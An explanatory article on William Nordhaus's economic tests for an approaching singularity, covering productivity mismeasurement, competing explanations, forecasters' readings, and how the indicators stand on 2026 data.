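Multiplying capital's share of income by information capital's share of all capital combines the two trends. If both continued as Nordhaus projected, and all capital earned the same return, information capital would receive 80% of income around 2150. Labor's share of income would have fallen to zero by then under the straight-line projection, so the date mainly shows how far these trends have to go.

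### Could bad measurement hide the acceleration?

In 2015 Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that official statistics missed. Nordhaus tested this by looking at the industries that use information technology. Suppose an airline buys much better computers and the statistics don't record the improvement. The airline then seems to carry more passengers with the same equipment, which appears as growth in its total factor productivity. Unrecorded progress in computing should therefore show up as unexplained productivity growth in other industries.

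He found no such pattern between 1987 and 2014. Productivity grew 7.6% a year in the industry that makes computers and electronics, but no other industry reached 3%. Of the 34 industries and sectors he listed, 14 grew more productive at a faster rate after 2000 than before, and 20 at a slower rate. Annual productivity growth rose from 2.1% to 3.2% in air transport and fell from 2.1% to 0.6% in rail. Some of the largest improvements were in data processing, film and telecommunications, but these industries sell information, so they are weak evidence about its use elsewhere. He noted that the test works best where output is easy to measure, as with steel or corn, and less well in finance and health care.

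The test cannot detect improvements in what consumers buy, such as phones, so he estimated the possible error there separately. In 2002 consumers bought 23% of the output of information technology industries, which came to about 2.5% of GDP. He assumed that statistics understated productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, which he considered an upper bound. In both drafts he writes that this would hide 0.025% of growth a year, but 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, ten times as much. The 0.025% figure also conflicts with another estimate in the 2017 draft, where an error of only 2 points a year in communications, a slightly smaller category, hides 0.05% of growth, twice as much.

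Nordhaus made a similar slip in 2015 when he estimated the value of free internet services. He assumed that 245 million adults spend 1.5 hours a day online, that a third of this time is personal, and that each personal hour is worth $9 more than what it replaced. He put the total at about $135 billion a year, or 0.7% of GDP, but these assumptions give about $400 billion, or 2%. Over the 20 years since 1995, that comes to about 0.1 percentage points of missing growth a year, instead of his 0.04.

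The corrected figures weaken Nordhaus's claim that mismeasurement "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown. Total factor productivity grew 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, compared with an average of 1.3% since 1949, and an extra 0.25 points would close most of that gap. The corrected figures still don't show an approaching singularity, since growth of 1.25% a year is far below 20%. In 2015 he agreed with Robert Gordon that the unmeasured benefits of earlier inventions, such as indoor plumbing and antibiotics, were far larger than those of information technology. If so, correcting the figures for every period would make the recent slowdown look worse.

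### A conclusion meant for rechecking

Nordhaus ended the 2015 draft by calling his conclusion tentative and based on trends up to that time. He suggested that anyone concerned about a singularity keep running the tests to see whether the trends change, and he hoped the tests would provide "a running scoreboard" of whether growth was stagnating, steady or accelerating. In the closing paragraph of the 2017 draft, he wrote that the singularity is not near and did not call this conclusion tentative. He used the word "tentative" again in the introduction to the 2021 article, as reprinted in *Professor Nordhaus*.

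## Whether the tests would give warning, and what the figures show in 2026

Nordhaus counted slow productivity growth as evidence that no singularity was approaching. The strength of that evidence depends on why growth slowed, and economists disagree about the cause.

### Two explanations of slow productivity growth

Robert Gordon thinks the most important inventions have already been made. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, cars, running water and modern medicine transformed daily life between 1870 and 1970, and could do so only once. Computers changed a narrower range of activities, and most of their effect on productivity came in the decade after the mid-1990s. If Gordon is right, Nordhaus's productivity test gave the correct answer.

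Nordhaus reviewed Gordon's book in the *New York Review of Books* in August 2016, under the title "Why Growth Will Fall". The chart behind his productivity test comes from this review and plots Gordon's estimates for each decade beside a second series that Nordhaus compiled. Because the test and Gordon's argument share much of their data, neither independently supports the other.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered another explanation in the same journal issue as Nordhaus's final article. A technology with many uses, such as electricity or AI, pays off only after firms have retrained their staff and reorganized their work. This preparation is an investment, but national accounts mostly leave it out. Suppose a firm takes five of its 100 workers off production to redesign its work around new software. Its recorded output falls by about 5% while its workforce stays the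 same, so it seems less productive. Years later, the firm produces more with no recorded increase in capital, and its productivity seems to grow faster than it really does. The three economists call this dip and later rise in measured productivity the "productivity J-curve".

If they are right, Nordhaus's productivity test is least reliable at the start of a transformation, when a warning would be most useful. His check for mismeasurement would not solve the problem. He looked for unrecorded improvements in computers, which would raise measured productivity in the industries that use computers. Unrecorded reorganization lowers measured productivity in the same industries, so the two errors could cancel out.

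The correction is modest, though. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that true total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. That is significant when growth is around 1% a year, but far too small to hide growth anywhere near 20%. The J-curve could also cause a false alarm. If firms finish reorganizing around AI and productivity growth picks up for a decade, the test will turn positive even if no singularity follows.

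The slowdown also troubled Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a singularity by 2045. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in which he describes a "productivity puzzle". If technology were causing net job losses, the economy would need fewer hours of work for the same output, so productivity would be rising markedly.

### How forecasters used the paper

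Robin Hanson took the results as evidence against Nordhaus's model, which he called far from the only possible model of a singularity. In *Failed Singularity Model*, he said Nordhaus's paper set a good standard for future work and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fits the data better. His reading also weakens the estimate that a singularity is a century away, because a model that fits the past badly is a poor guide to when one would happen.

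Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, discussed the final article in *Are we approaching the singularity?* They compared it with work by David Roodman, who fitted a curve to 12,000 years of world output. If output kept following that curve, it would become infinite by 2047.

The person who started the discussion took Nordhaus to mean that a singularity before 2100 was unlikely, perhaps less than 10% likely. One commenter agreed that weak productivity growth and slow trends in capital count against an early singularity. On economic arguments alone, they put the chance of one by 2100 at probably below 50%, but still saw a meaningful chance of one soon. In a later comment, apparently the same person expected a delay of at least 20 to 40 years compared with Roodman's curve, because periods of stagnation tend to persist. They added that population growth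 may have driven past acceleration and is unlikely to do so again.

Another commenter, apparently Max Daniel, disputed that Nordhaus's model is more detailed and trustworthy than Roodman's. Nordhaus includes more economic theory, but Roodman allows for random variation and assumes less about what causes growth. The commenter who expected a delay agreed, and noted that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data.

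Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, looked at similar evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He found no sign that growth was speeding up in the richest countries, where output per person has risen about 2% a year for 150 years. But growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

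Davidson explains both trends with one feedback loop. Until about 1880, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and the loop broke. AI that could replace workers would restore it, because extra output could pay for more AI systems. If he is right, growth should stay steady until such AI exists, so steady growth is weak evidence about what happens afterwards. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and he gave the steady trend more weight for the near future.

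In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. They judged most unlikely to be decisive, but thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. Like Davidson, they asked what would happen if AI could broadly replace human labor. Productivity data from before such AI exists cannot settle that question.

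Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Nordhaus's estimate of "100 years or more" as one of several views among economists. It does so while arguing that extremely rapid growth is plausible, because Nordhaus also showed that such growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs.

### How much warning a sudden change would give

Nordhaus projected trends from decades when machines could do little of the work that people do. If AI suddenly made capital a much better substitute for labor, those trends would no longer be a good guide. Nordhaus himself saw no reason for the elasticity of substitution between the two to stay constant. Growiec and Prettner describe how the main source of growth would shift from technology that makes workers more productive, as in the twentieth century, to the accumulation of computing power and robots once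 production no longer depends on human input.

The best reply is that investment and capital's share of income should change before output takes off. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year only when the capital share is about 80%, so the share would have to rise a long way first. His model can show how long this would take if, for example, the share started at 40%, the elasticity jumped to a new value, and effective capital per worker then grew 10% a year.

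| Elasticity after the jump | Rise in capital share in the first year | Time from 40% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.5 percentage points | 94 years |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 38 years |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 24 years |
| Perfect substitution | 2.3 points | 19 years |

Even if capital became a perfect substitute for labor overnight, the capital share would take 19 years to reach 80%. In the first year, it would rise about five times as fast as in Nordhaus's projection. His projected date would be badly wrong, but anyone who repeated the test every year would probably notice the faster rise within a few years. They would need more than one reading because booms and recessions also move the capital share.

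There would be less warning if capital improved faster. AI chip performance per dollar has recently risen about 49% a year. If all effective capital per worker grew at that rate and could replace labor perfectly, the capital share would rise from 40% to 80% in about four and a half years. That assumption is extreme, since buildings and trucks do not improve as fast as chips.

The capital share might also fail to give a warning. In one example by Aghion, Jones and Jones, machines take over task after task while labor keeps about two thirds of income. The capital share would then stay flat through most of the automation.

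Financial markets could give an earlier sign, but only if investors see the change coming. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so real interest rates should rise before growth does.

Nordhaus expected the decline of labor's share to "flash warning signals" and leave people time to think about how society should adapt. His model supports this expectation if technology improves at the rate he simulated. But a warning of four or five years would be little longer than a US presidential term.

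### The scoreboard in 2026

On the latest official data, the tests give the same pattern of results as before.

| Test | Nordhaus's last reading | Latest reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of total factor productivity | 1.0% a year, 2000–2014 | 1.0% a year, 2019–2025 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising 0.4 to 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Still rising; labor's share at a record low in mid-2026 | Positive |
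| Capital-output ratio | Falling 0.2% a year, 2000–2012 | Falling 0.1% a year, 2019–2025 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of capital | 10.1% in 2012 | Still rising, on similar measures | Positive |
| Growth of real pay, private business | 1.5% a year, 2000–2013 | Below 2.2% in the year to mid-2026 | Negative |

Total factor productivity in private business outside farming grew 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Average growth since 2019 is above the 0.6% a year of 2007–2019 but no higher than the rate Nordhaus found. Single years are a poor guide to the trend, since the yearly figures in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) include a rise of 3.9% in 2021 and a fall of 1.1% in 2022.

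News reports usually give output per hour instead, which rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). This measure also rises when workers get more equipment. Output per hour grew 2.2% in 2025. Total factor productivity accounted for 0.8 points of that, additional capital for 0.9 and changes in workforce skills for 0.4. Output per hour has grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947, though the Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) describes much discussion of a productivity revival.

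The closest current figure for capital's share comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Labor received 52.8% of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.2% may not be comparable with Nordhaus's 40% for 2015, because official series differ in how they treat taxes and the earnings of the self-employed.

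The capital-output ratio needs a substitute too. Nordhaus used the stock of capital. The bureau instead measures the services capital provides, which gives more weight to assets that wear out quickly, such as computers. By this measure, total capital has grown slightly more slowly than output since 2019, but software has grown much faster.

| Growth relative to output, per year | 1990–2000 | 2000–2007 | 2007–2019 | 2019–2024 |
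|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capital | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | −0.1% |
| Information-processing equipment | 9.6% | 6.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Software | 9.9% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 7.9% |
| Research and development | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

*Growth of capital input minus growth of output in private nonfarm business. The last column uses average output growth for 2019–2025.*

Software and research have sped up, which is what Nordhaus was looking for, while equipment has continued to slow. These detailed figures end in 2024, so they miss the spending on AI data centers in 2025 and 2026.

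It is also unclear which way the capital-output ratio should move. The most direct successor to Nordhaus's set of tests is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Connacher Murphy and Phil Trammell. It keeps his tests of productivity, the capital share and information capital, but drops the capital-output ratio. They argue that the ratio might rise at first, if capital accumulates before automation raises output much, but would fall later as each unit of capital produced more and more.

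For information capital, the lab reports that software and research are still gaining share among business assets. Information-processing equipment is back to the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s. Nordhaus included housing in total capital and the lab does not, so its figures are not comparable with his 10.1%.

Nordhaus's wage test adjusts pay for the price of what workers produce. Pay measured this way grows more slowly than output per hour whenever labor's share falls. Labor's share fell over the year to a record low, so real pay must have grown less than the 2.2% rise in output per hour. Real pay grew 2.6% a year in the 1990s. Adjusted for consumer prices, which matter more to workers, hourly pay fell 0.1%.

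Counting unmeasured benefits would raise economic growth only slightly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid for it. That is a little over half a percent of US output. Spread over the years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it would add less than 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth.

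### An investment boom or machines replacing workers

Both positive results could come from a boom in AI investment and profits, without machines replacing many workers. Firms that buy more chips and software raise information capital's share of all capital even if they keep all their staff. If they also earn higher profits, capital's share of income rises too.

The recent fall in labor's share shows how hard it is to tell these apart. If firms' prices rose as fast as consumer prices in the year to mid-2026, labor's share fell by about 1.2 percentage points. In the calculation above, a jump in the elasticity to two would have a similar effect. But profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 17.8% in the same year, and strong demand or higher markups can raise profits. Hours worked in nonfarm business rose 0.2%, although output grew 2.5%.

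Software investment is also ambiguous evidence. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that software investment grew 11.1% a year from 2019 to 2024, and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats it as a proxy for AI adoption. But much of this period came before ChatGPT. In the bureau's data, the amount of software that firms use grew 9.6% in 2024, less than the 10.6% average for 2019–2024. Spending on software also does not show whether the software replaces workers or helps them.

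The Stanford lab has a more direct measure, an estimate of how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital across its whole supply chain. If machines could build more machines without human labor, this share would reach 100%. For electronics, it is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is below its peak earlier this century.

In July 2026, the lab rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. The strong ones are the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets. A strong rating means an indicator is unusually high compared with its 2010 level, after allowing for random variation, so a share that has kept rising at its old pace can receive one. The lab describes both shares as continuing their historical trends. The rating for real interest rates moved from neutral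 in June to mild in July. Overall, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June edition, Trammell wrote that the economic data still showed little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.
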